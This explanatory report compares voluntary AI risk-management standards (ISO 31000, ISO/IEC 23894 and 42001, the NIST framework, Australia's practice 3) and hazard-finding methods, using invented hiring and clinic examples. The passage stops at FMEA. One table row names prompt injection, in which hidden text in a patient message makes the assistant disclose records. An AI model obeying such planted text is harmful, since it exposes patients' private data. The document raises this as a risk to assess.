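# Risk assessment under voluntary AI safety standards: finding hazards, reducing them, and the expertise required

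## What are voluntary AI safety standards, and what do they mean by hazard and risk?

Voluntary AI safety standards are published documents that describe how an organisation should find the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause harm, judge how serious each one is, and reduce those that are too serious. No law requires anyone to follow them. Governments, international standards bodies and AI companies all write them, and most of those in use today date from 2023 or later. Much of their vocabulary is older and comes from product safety and corporate risk management. These two professions use the word "risk" differently, and the difference affects which problems an assessor ranks highest.

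The documents fall into three families. The first, government guidance, comes from public agencies and addresses organisations of every kind. Australia published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" in September 2024. A year later, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) condensed the ten into six practices and widened the audience to include companies that build AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST is now revising that framework, and the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

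International standards come from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which are federations of national standards bodies. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations should manage their AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management. The remaining family consists of frontier AI frameworks, the policies that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish for their own most capable models. These frameworks deal with severe risks and usually specify capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards.

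### What "voluntary" leaves in place

A company can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking any rule, but its AI system must still comply with existing laws. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre lists the main Australian ones. A company can be liable in negligence if it fails to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to people it owes a duty of care. Consumer law prohibits misleading statements, including those a chatbot generates. Privacy law governs the personal information in a system's inputs and outputs, and since June 2025 people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Anti-discrimination law applies when a system's output excludes someone because of a protected attribute such as age, race or disability.

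The boundary is harder to draw in the European Union, because some voluntary documents exist to help companies obey a binding law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes its codes of practice as voluntary tools for meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act. It also describes "harmonised standards", which are technical specifications that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts such a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then comply with the Act in another way.

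A voluntary standard can also indicate what mandatory rules may require. When Australia issued its ten guardrails, the Australian Government's *Introduction to the standard* said that the first nine closely matched mandatory guardrails then being considered for high-risk uses.

### Harm, hazard and risk in one example

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, and its recruiters interview only the people near the top. The vendor trained the software on the retailer's own past hiring decisions. Past managers tended to pass over people who had taken a long break from work, and the software now gives such people lower scores. (The example and its figures are invented.)

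Harm is the injury or damage itself. The classic definition, in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, covers damage to people's health, to property and to the environment. Guide 51 is written for people who draft standards, and its definition suits faulty physical products better than faulty rankings, so AI guidance uses the word more broadly. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre includes infringements of rights, lost job opportunities, discrimination against groups, and damage to social structures such as elections and access to education. Under this broader definition, a qualified applicant who is denied an interview because she spent three years caring for a parent has suffered harm.

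A hazard is a potential source of harm, which in this example is the pattern that lowers the scores of people with career breaks. The hazard is present as soon as the vendor finishes training the software, even if nobody has yet applied for a job. "Risk source" is a broader term. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), a vocabulary of risk terms, uses it for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and treats hazards as one kind. If nobody at the retailer is responsible for checking who gets rejected, that gap is also a risk source. It would hurt no one by itself, but together with the skewed scores it lets the harm go on for years.

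Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood into three parts: how many people the hazard reaches, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose 100 well-qualified people with career breaks apply in a year. All 100 are exposed. The hazardous event is a score that puts a qualified person below the interview line, and it happens to 40 of them. If nobody looks at the rejected applications, all 40 lose their chance. The inherent risk, which is the risk before anyone applies controls, is therefore a likelihood of 40 in 100 and a severity of losing a possible job.

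A control, or mitigation, is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The retailer might have a recruiter reread every rejected application that shows a career break. If she reverses 30 of the 40 wrongful rejections, the residual risk is 10 in 100. An appeal process that gets wrongly rejected applicants a late interview could reduce the severity of the harm without changing its likelihood.

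Specialists are wary of the word "safe" because some residual risk nearly always remains. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they advise writers to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", since the usual name sounds like a guarantee. They also ask designers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Foreseeable misuse is a use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. An example would be a store manager who runs current staff through the applicant-ranking software to decide on redundancies.

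Risk assessment means identifying risks, analysing how large they are, and evaluating whether they are acceptable. Risk management is the whole process around it, from setting the scope and criteria to mitigation, monitoring and record-keeping. A risk register lists the risks, their estimated size, their controls and the people responsible for them. An impact assessment examines how a system affects the people exposed to it, and its findings are used in the risk assessment.

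### Two meanings of risk

The sums above use the safety definition of risk in Guide 51. The other widely used definition is in ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, and its companion vocabulary, which define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The wording is the same in the vocabulary's 2021 draft and its published text, *Risk management* (2022). ISO wrote this vocabulary for the risks that organisations face, and the objectives are normally the organisation's own. An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, for better or worse, so the chance that the ranking software performs better than planned is also a risk in this sense. ISO add that a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another.

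Managers who correctly apply the two recognised definitions of risk can rank the same problems in opposite orders. Before the recruiter's check is added, the career-break fault wrongly rejects 40 people a year. This costs the retailer almost nothing, because it has more good applicants than vacancies and still fills every post. The rejected applicants get a form email and never learn the reason. If an outage takes the software offline for a week before Christmas, the retailer pays $60,000 for agency staff to sort applications by hand, and applicants hear back a few days late. A manager who ranks problems by their effect on the retailer's objectives will put the outage first by a wide margin, while one who ranks them by the likelihood and severity of harm to people will put the career-break fault first and may not list the outage at all.

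ISO 31000 does take some account of outsiders. ISO notes that objectives can include health, safety and environmental goals, and that they relate to the needs of all relevant interested parties. If the retailer adopts fair treatment of applicants as an objective, the career-break fault becomes a higher priority. The law also gives the retailer a reason to prioritise it, because after a successful discrimination claim the applicant's loss becomes a loss for the retailer too. But an applicant who does not know why she was rejected is unlikely to sue, and an organisation chooses its own objectives. Guide 51 leaves less to the organisation's choice because it defines risk in terms of harm.

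Writers on AI safety have mostly favoured the Guide 51 approach. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals, and criticises existing international AI standards for leaning towards the former. The Commission has asked for a new quality management standard on the grounds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match what the AI Act requires. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, because Guide 51 is meant to protect people from harm.

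Government guidance mixes the two. NIST adapt their definition from ISO 31000 and accept that consequences can be good or bad, but for negative impacts they use the likelihood and magnitude of harm, including harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet. The Australian guidance is less consistent. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's glossary describes risk assessment as emphasising financial, reputational and legal consequences for the organisation, and leaves effects on other people to impact assessment. But in the practices themselves, the Centre first ask risk assessors to identify the severity and likelihood of harms to stakeholders. A company that relied on the glossary would carry out a narrower assessment than the practices call for.

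The same split affects the question of how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as what is accepted in a given context on the basis of society's current values. NIST define risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. But *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same NIST framework, acknowledges that residual risk falls directly on end users and affected communities. In the retailer's case, the managers decide how many wrongful rejections to accept, and the applicants bear them.

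### Developers, deployers and the AI lifecycle

More than one organisation is usually involved in an AI system. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it to provide a product or service to customers or its own staff. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also distinguishes the developer of a model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, from the developer of the complete system, which adds databases, filters and a user interface. The retailer's software might use a language model from one company and a recruitment product from another, with the retailer as deployer. One organisation can have several of these roles, and a deployer that customises a system heavily may also become a developer.

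The AI lifecycle is the series of stages a system passes through. The Australian Government's *Introduction to the standard* assigned design, data, training, building and testing to developers, and integration, deployment and monitoring to deployers. The later guidance also covers retirement, the final stage, when an organisation takes the system out of service.

This division of labour also divides knowledge of the risks. NIST observe that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, while deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method. A risk can also lie dormant during testing and grow as the system or its surroundings change. In the retailer's case, the vendor knows how it trained the software but not how many applicants have career breaks.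 The retailer could count them, but it may not know that the software treats them differently.

### Why AI strains ordinary software practice

Software companies managed risk long before machine learning became common, and some of what they learned still applies, but the behaviour of a machine-learning system comes from a different source. In conventional software, according to the Australian Government's *Risks and harms*, developers explicitly define all the logic. If a conventional program marked applicants down for career breaks, it would contain an instruction to do so, which a reviewer could find and delete. The developer of a machine-learning system instead chooses an objective and a set of data, and runs an algorithm that produces a model to fit them. No single line in the retailer's software mentions career breaks. The pattern is spread across many numerical values, and the practical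 way to discover it is to feed in test applications and compare the scores.

Testing a system once is not enough, because its behaviour can change. NIST note that the data behind a system may change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly, in ways that affect how well it works. Speed and scale can also increase the harm. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre warn that a biased shortlisting system could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices. NIST also note that many people see AI systems as more objective than humans, whether or not they are. This tendency to trust the output weakens any control that relies on a recruiter overruling a score.

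Not every AI system is dangerous. The Australian Government gives the example of an algorithm that suggests when to reorder stock, where the worst likely outcome for a customer is a late delivery. This is a narrow system, meaning it performs a specific task, so its assessor can at least write down what it is for. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is not limited to a specific task, which makes Guide 51 hard to apply. Under the guide, the assessor begins with the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, but a model that drafts letters for an accounts department can also write malware or impersonate a customer. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre considers it impossible to evaluate every use of such a system before release.

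Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 give these organisations limited help because, although both standards date from 2023, they primarily address narrow AI systems.

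## What steps does a risk assessment follow in the main voluntary frameworks?

Most voluntary AI frameworks follow a sequence of steps from ISO 31000. An organisation decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept, finds the risks, estimates their size, compares them with its limits, and treats the ones that are too large. ISO wrote this sequence for risks of every kind, and the AI frameworks add material to the steps or rearrange them. They also differ on larger matters, such as whether an outside auditor can certify the work and whose losses the assessor has to count.

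### The ISO 31000 sequence

A risk assessment starts by setting the scope, context and criteria. ISO (2018) advises an organisation to define the scope by settling which decisions the assessment has to support, what period and places it covers, what it leaves out, who is responsible and what records to keep. The retailer with the applicant-ranking software might limit its assessment to outside applicants for shop jobs over the coming year. The context is everything around the system that affects the risk, including discrimination law, the local labour market and the organisation itself. For instance, a recruitment team that earns bonuses for filling posts quickly has a reason not to reread rejected applications.

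The criteria are the limits for judging each risk. The organisation specifies how much and what type of risk it may take, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will account for combinations of risks. ISO asks the organisation to set the criteria before the assessment begins, though it can amend them later. A retailer that finds 40 wrongful rejections in 100 before choosing a limit could set the limit at 50 to make that result acceptable. This step normally produces a short scope document with the criteria attached.

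In the next step, identification, the assessors find and describe the risks. They should include risks whose sources the organisation does not control, such as a vendor's choice of training data. They should also consider their own biases and gaps in knowledge. This step usually produces a risk register, which at this stage describes the risks without estimating their size.

In the analysis step, the analyst estimates the size of each risk, considering how likely the event is, how bad its consequences would be, how well the existing controls work, and how much confidence the estimate deserves. The result can be a number, a verbal rating or both. ISO asks analysts to record the assumptions, disagreements and weak data behind an estimate and report them to the decision-maker. An entry of "40 in 100" in the retailer's register should therefore note that the figure comes from one year of applications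 and one recruiter's opinion of who was well qualified. For events that are both severe and highly uncertain, ISO recommends combining techniques but gives no further guidance, so the hardest cases depend largely on the analyst's judgment.

In the evaluation step, the organisation compares each result with the criteria. It can then do nothing further, consider treatments, analyse the risk in more depth, keep the existing controls, or reconsider its objectives. A retailer that reconsiders its objectives might conclude that software should not rank applicants at all. The organisation records its decision, and someone at the right level then validates it.

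Treatment means choosing what to do about a risk and doing it. An organisation can avoid the activity, remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood or consequences, share it through a contract or insurance, or knowingly retain it. ISO also allows an organisation to increase a risk to pursue an opportunity. This makes sense when a company is risking its own money, but much less sense when rejected applicants bear the loss. Insurance has a similar weakness, because it might pay the retailer's costs after a discrimination claim but would not get the applicant an interview. ISO tells organisations to look beyond economics to their obligations and stakeholders' views, but the choice of treatment still has to fit the organisation's own objectives.

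ISO describes the treatment plan in more detail than any other document. The plan gives the reasons for the chosen treatment, the people who approve it and carry it out, the actions, resources and constraints, the performance measures, the reporting arrangements and the dates. Once the treatment is running, the organisation checks whether it works, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats the risk again if it is not. If no treatment reduces the risk enough, the organisation keeps the risk on record and continues to review it. Treatment can also create new risks. For example, the recruiter who rereads applications with career breaks may learn that some applicants were ill, and the retailer then has to protect that health information.

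Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping accompany every step. ISO distinguishes communication, which tells people about a risk, from consultation, which collects their views to inform a decision. For example, the retailer communicates by posting a notice on its careers page, and consults by asking people with career breaks what error rate they would consider fair. ISO also notes that, although the steps are presented in sequence, organisations go back and repeat them in practice. In October 2024, ISO listed the standard, formally titled *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), for revision, so the text may change soon.

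### What the ISO/IEC standards add for AI

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 23894, supplements ISO 31000 and is hard to follow without it. The clauses have the same numbers in both documents. Where ISO/IEC 23894 has nothing to add about AI, it refers the reader to ISO 31000, as it does for three of the eight risk management principles.

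Most of the additions to the other five principles concern change, missing information and people outside the organisation. Assessments go out of date quickly because some AI systems keep adapting after release and laws about AI change often. Past incidents are a weak guide to likelihood because the technology is new. ISO/IEC advise developers to track how customers use their systems and, if contracts or intellectual property rights prevent this, to record the restriction as part of their risk management. They also suggest that stakeholders help define fairness and bias in automated decision-making.

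Three annexes provide common AI-related objectives, common risk sources, and an example that maps the risk management process onto the AI lifecycle. The list of objectives is useful because ISO 31000 ties risk to objectives, so if the retailer forgets to list an objective such as fairness, the career-break fault may be left out of the register. Assessors can use the list of risk sources as prompts when they identify risks.

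ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO 31000 offers only guidance, and ISO rules out certification against it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must have a defined process for risk assessment, another for risk treatment, and another for assessing how its AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. It must carry out all three at planned intervals and keep records of the results, so the auditor can inspect each step. It must also produce a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and gives its reasons for including some and leaving out others.

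This kind of certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any one product. The retailer's vendor could hold a valid certificate while its software gave lower scores to people with career breaks, if the vendor had followed its process and accepted the risk under its own criteria.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on the impact assessment, including when to do one and what to record about a system's uses, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affects. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre, in a glossary entry that draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and a 2024 draft of 42005, notes that impact assessments usually contain no detailed analysis of likelihood. If the retailer paired such an impact assessment with a risk assessment that covered only its own losses, it would know that applicants with career breaks can lose out and what a lawsuit would cost, but it would have no estimate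 of how many applicants the fault rejects. ISO/IEC 42001 reduces this danger by requiring the organisation to consider the impact results in its risk assessment, but someone still has to estimate the likelihoods.

### The NIST framework and its revision

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) organises risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, instead of a sequence of steps. It divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, inventory of AI systems, training, and the executives responsible for decisions about risk. The other functions can apply to a single system. NIST stresses that the framework is not a checklist and that users may take the functions in any order, although it expects most to start with Map once Govern is in place.

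Map covers roughly what ISO calls scope, context and identification. The team documents what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, and how it might affect individuals, communities and society. The team also estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports, so part of ISO's analysis step happens before Measure begins. At the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. ISO 31000 also lets an organisation abandon an activity, but only as an outcome of evaluation or treatment. Under NIST's framework, the retailer could drop the ranking software at the end of Map, before paying for any tests.

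Measure consists mainly of testing, before release and during use. The team starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. This rule is valuable because people can easily leave unmeasured risks out of a report full of numbers. NIST wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. For safety, the team has to show that the residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely.

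NIST's Manage function corresponds to ISO's evaluation and treatment. The organisation decides again whether to go ahead, ranks the risks, and then mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each one. It considers whether a method without AI would work instead, and it makes someone responsible for switching off a system that departs from its intended use. It also documents the residual risks for the system's buyers and users. ISO 31000 has a similar instruction to make stakeholders aware of the remaining risk, but NIST specifies which groups to inform.

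NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. According to the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. NIST also states there that version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, "is being revised". NIST's pages show no version 2.0, although some commercial websites describe one.

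The revision will probably change the Core as well as the introduction. Under one of the six Govern categories, organisations are to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce, one of the subjects the White House wants removed. Readers looking for the framework may also be confused by a change of name. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's main page on the subject, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and still lists the AI Risk Management Framework.

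### Australia: from guardrail 2 to practice 3

In the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, risk assessment came under guardrail 2. In *The 10 guardrails*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources divided it into work for the whole organisation and work for each system. Organisations were to set a risk tolerance, criteria for acceptable and unacceptable risks, and a method of assessment. They were then to assess every AI system on this basis, including systems they had bought, and add an impact assessment wherever a system might expose people to harm. The Department also warned organisations not to overlook AI's harms because of its potential benefits.

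Since October 2025 the equivalent text has been practice 3 of the Guidance for AI Adoption. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre published a table matching the old items to the new ones, and most of guardrail 2 reappears in practice 3. The triage step has no equivalent in the 2024 standard. The treatment of benefits has also changed. Assessors must now consider the consequence of not deploying a system, and practice 3 does not repeat the Department's warning. This is reasonable, since a hospital that turns down a good diagnostic tool may leave patients worse off, but it also gives a project's sponsor an argument for deployment while the assessor is adding up the harms.

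Practice 3 begins, as ISO 31000 does, with the organisation's tolerance and criteria. Triage follows. Its purpose is to pick out the systems that may pose an enhanced or unacceptable risk, and the National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) provides seven yes-or-no questions for the job:

1. Does the system handle personal, sensitive or confidential information?
2. Does it deal directly with end users, with considerable freedom in how it responds?
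3. Does it act autonomously at scale, or in a way that would make human intervention difficult?
4. Does it make or support decisions about people who are vulnerable, marginalised or underrepresented?
5. Does it operate in a regulated area, or can it have legal effects on individuals?
6. Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest, reverse or redress?
7. Does it serve many purposes, or adapt easily to uses its makers did not intend?

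If any answer is "yes", the proposal may need closer oversight, and the Centre recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning starts. The retailer would answer "yes" at least twice, because the ranking software processes applicants' personal information and rejected applicants cannot easily contest their scores.

The questions are quick to answer, but an organisation that applied them literally would send most of its AI projects to the committee, even though the National AI Centre says it aims to keep minor projects from overloading the governance process. The Centre gives a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings as an example of a system that needs less attention, yet such a chatbot would normally collect names and telephone numbers, which is a "yes" to the first question. The tool has no scoring system to distinguish one "yes" from seven. Organisations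 may adapt the questions, and many will need to. The Centre also says that triage does not replace a risk assessment, which practice 3 requires for every system.

The system-level assessment has seven parts. The assessors:

- identify how severe and how likely the harms to stakeholders are, using the impact assessment;
- identify the legal, commercial and reputational risks to the organisation;
- consider risks in the handling of data at each stage of the lifecycle;
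- trace the sources and pathways through which the system could produce each risk;
- compare the estimated risks with the criteria;
- document any use that poses an unacceptable risk;
- report the results to the relevant stakeholders.

The order is a little strange, because the estimate of likelihood comes before the analysis of how the harm would arise. The retailer could hardly have estimated 40 wrongful rejections in 100 without first finding that the software lowers the scores of people with career breaks. An assessor would do better to do that analysis first and then return to the estimates.

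If a risk exceeds the criteria, the organisation writes a treatment plan to avoid, transfer, accept or reduce it, then measures the risk again once the controls are working. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also asks for a deployment plan that sets out how the organisation will respond, recover and communicate if a residual risk leads to harm. The organisation records the assessments, treatment plan and review dates in an AI register, which is an inventory of its AI systems.

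Organisations repeat the assessment at regular intervals, when the system or its use changes significantly, and when someone finds a new risk. A change of use is easy to miss because the software may stay the same. The Centre gives the example of a chatbot that answers simple questions during office hours, when a staff member can watch it. If the company leaves it running overnight without supervision and lets it take harder questions, the risk grows even though the model is the same.

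### Singapore, Japan and China

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (second edition, 2020) contains a matrix of the probability and severity of harm, which organisations use to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system's decisions. The government added frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in 2026. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024 and have since updated, give separate guidance to AI developers, companies that provide AI services, and businesses that use those services.

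China's AI Safety Governance Framework, written by a national cybersecurity standards committee, reached version 2.0 in September 2025. It begins with a catalogue of risks and pairs them with technical and organisational countermeasures, whereas an organisation that uses ISO 31000 or the NIST framework has to draw up its own list of risks. A ready-made catalogue saves work and makes it harder to leave out an awkward risk, but this one reflects the committee's priorities, which include national security and social order.

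### Where the frameworks differ

| Framework | Level | Certifiable? | Whose harm counts | How prescriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Any, from strategy to a single project | No | The organisation's, through its objectives | Advice on each step |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Any | No | As in ISO 31000, with more attention to stakeholders and society | Advice specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisation, with impact assessments of systems | Yes | The organisation's, and that of individuals, groups and society | Requirements, with a free choice of method |
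| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Single system | No | Individuals, groups and society | Advice on what to examine and record |
| NIST AI RMF (2023) | Organisation (Govern) and single system (the rest) | No | Individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet | 72 outcomes, from which users may select |
| National Artificial Intelligence Centre, practice 3 (2025) | Organisation and single system | No | Stakeholders and the organisation | Instructions, including seven parts of an assessment |

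A company could combine these documents by seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, taking its list of risk sources from 23894, and borrowing NIST's early go/no-go decision. The difference in wording affects how easily an outsider can check the result. NIST describes end states, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", and leaves the organisation to work out how to reach them. The Australian guidance gives instructions, so a reviewer can check whether any of an assessment's seven parts are missing. Neither approach shows whether the assessors did the work well.

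All six frameworks leave the organisation to decide how much risk is too much. ISO asks it to take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views when it sets its criteria, and the National Artificial Intelligence Centre allows criteria that come from regulators or stakeholders. Suppose two retailers use the same ranking software, and one tolerates 10 wrongful rejections in 100 while the other tolerates 40. Either might be breaking discrimination law, but both could complete every step of the frameworks correctly and hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

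## How do organisations find the hazards in an AI system?

The main frameworks call for organisations to identify risks but don't prescribe a method. AI assessors now borrow several methods that safety engineers have developed since the 1940s. They also consult lists of known AI risks and reports of past incidents, talk to the people affected, and deliberately try to make the system fail. The choice of methods matters because organisations can't score or control a hazard they haven't found.

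The methods are easiest to compare on one small system. Suppose a clinic lets patients send messages through its website. An assistant built on a large language model reads each message and the patient's medication list, then drafts a reply, which a clinician approves, edits or discards. The clinic copies medication lists from its main records system once a night, and the assistant reads the copy. (The clinic and its figures are invented.)

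### Scoping

Before looking for hazards, assessors record the system's purpose and scope. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to document each system's intended uses, foreseeable misuse, capabilities, limitations and expected context. The clinic might define the intended use as drafting replies to routine questions about appointments, test results and existing prescriptions. Advice on a new symptom would then fall outside that use, but assessors would still have to consider how often patients will request it.

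Foreseeable misuse takes more imagination to identify. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) ask model developers to identify foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses", such as producing disinformation or helping someone obtain weapons. The clinic's list would be more ordinary. A clinician at the end of a long shift might approve drafts without reading them, a receptionist might use a clinician's login to clear the backlog, and a patient with chest pain might send a message instead of calling an ambulance. None of these people means any harm, so the clinic would miss all three if it listed only attackers.

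The system boundary determines which parts the assessors examine. Ziosi and colleagues find little practical guidance on drawing it for systems that combine several suppliers' products, and no standard way of listing what such a system depends on. They warn that assessors can miss hazards where the parts connect. In the clinic, one company supplies the language model, another the records system and a third the review screen. If each company assessed only its own product, nobody would check what happens to a prescription that a doctor changes after the nightly copy.

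One workable rule is to limit the assessment to what the people doing the work can control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. By this rule, the clinic's assessment covers its review screen, its staffing and the number of messages each clinician has to answer. It excludes the model company's training data, although the clinic can still ask about them.

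Official categories can speed up scoping, but a wrong category can lead assessors to look for the wrong hazards. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may exploit the definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. A vendor could describe the assistant as "administrative" because a clinician signs every reply, and assessors who accepted the label might never look for clinical hazards.

The scope also lists the people affected, including those who never use the system. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard, IEEE 7010-2020, whose list for driverless cars includes passengers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. For the clinic, the list would include patients, clinicians, relatives who write on a patient's behalf, and pharmacists who get phone calls when a reply is confusing.

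### Lists of known risks

The easiest way to start is to go through an existing list. The risk sources in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 include a complex environment, hardware faults, problems in the system's lifecycle, lack of transparency, and technology that is not ready for the job. The clinic might read "lack of transparency" and notice that its review screen does not show where a dose in the draft came from, or read "lifecycle" and ask what happens when the vendor replaces the model.

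NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the volume subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The clinic could turn them into questions like these:

| Risk in NIST's profile | Question for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Could anyone use the message form to get weapons advice from the model? |
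| Confabulation (confident but false content) | Could a draft invent a test result? |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | What does the assistant draft when a patient mentions self-harm? |
| Data privacy | Could a draft reveal another patient's details? |
| Environmental impacts | How much computing does each draft need? |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Are drafts worse for patients who write in a second language? |
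| Human-AI configuration, including over-reliance | Do clinicians stop reading drafts closely? |
| Information integrity | Does a draft present an opinion as a fact? |
| Information security | Could text hidden in a message make the assistant disclose records? |
| Intellectual property | Does a draft copy a publisher's leaflet? |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Little to ask, because the risk concerns imagery and the assistant writes text |
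| Value chain and component integration | Who checked the suppliers of the model and the records link? |

Some of the listed risks matter far more than others here. NIST gives a medical example of confabulation, in which a false summary of a patient's information leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The profile covers only risks for which evidence existed in July 2024. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems and acknowledged that some risks are unknown, so an assessor who uses the list today has to consider whether evidence has since emerged for other risks.

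The largest collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, a free database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The database opened in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025). The number of distinct dangers is smaller than the number of entries, because the researchers recorded each risk as its source described it, and different sources often describe the same danger in different words.

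Users can filter the database by cause and by domain. Causes are classified by whether a human or an AI system brings about the risk, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The seven domains are divided into 24 subdomains, such as "overreliance and unsafe use". The clinic could select risks that an AI system causes unintentionally after deployment, then read the entries on overreliance, privacy and false information.

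The repository is also the best evidence that any single list has gaps. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) counts how many of the 24 subdomains each document mentions. By March 2025 it covered 65 documents, which mentioned eight subdomains on average and 19 at most. Overreliance appeared in 32% of the documents and unequal performance across groups in 17%. If the clinic had picked one of these documents at random, there was about a two in three chance that it would not cover the risk of clinicians trusting the drafts too much.

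Ziosi and colleagues cite a related warning from Koessler and Schuett that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. A clinic could fill its table with answers to all twelve of NIST's questions and reasonably feel it had finished, even though none of the questions leads directly to the nightly copy of the medication lists. A general list names kinds of harm but doesn't describe how this clinic moves its data.

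### Guidewords

Guideword methods start from the system's design. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), which comes from the process industries, a team goes through the system one step at a time. For each step, the team states what the designers intended, picks a parameter, and combines it with short prompts, called guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less". Each combination suggests a departure from the intention. The team then records the departure's possible causes, its consequences, and the controls that already exist.

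In one step, the assistant reads the patient's medication list. Applied to this step, "no" means the list is missing because the overnight copy failed, and the draft recommends a common painkiller to someone on blood thinners. "More" means the list includes drugs that belong to another patient of the same name, and the draft mentions them. "Less" means the list omits a drug that a hospital prescribed. Teams can also add words about time, such as "late", which leads them to the hazard that the general lists missed. If the doctor changes a dose in the morning, the assistant drafts replies with the old dose until the next copy.

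The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is a looser version of HAZOP. A facilitator leads a brainstorming session using broader prompts, such as "timing" and "amount", to generate questions. What if a patient describes a dangerous side effect at 11 p.m. and nobody opens the queue until 8 a.m.? What if the number of messages doubles in the flu season? A group can cover a whole system faster with SWIFT than with HAZOP, but it is more likely to skip a step. Both methods depend on who takes part, since only someone who knows about the nightly copy will think to ask about it.

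Guidewords work best when the design intention is precise. Chemical engineers know what "more" means for the pressure in a pipe, but the clinic's team would struggle to say what it means for the reassurance in a draft, or at what point reassurance becomes a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues note more generally that engineers developed these techniques for bounded, deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same output. A language model, however, can draft two different replies to the same message.

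### Failure modes and fishbones

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) divides a system into functions or components and asks how each one could fail. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set it out in seven steps, which the clinic could follow like this:

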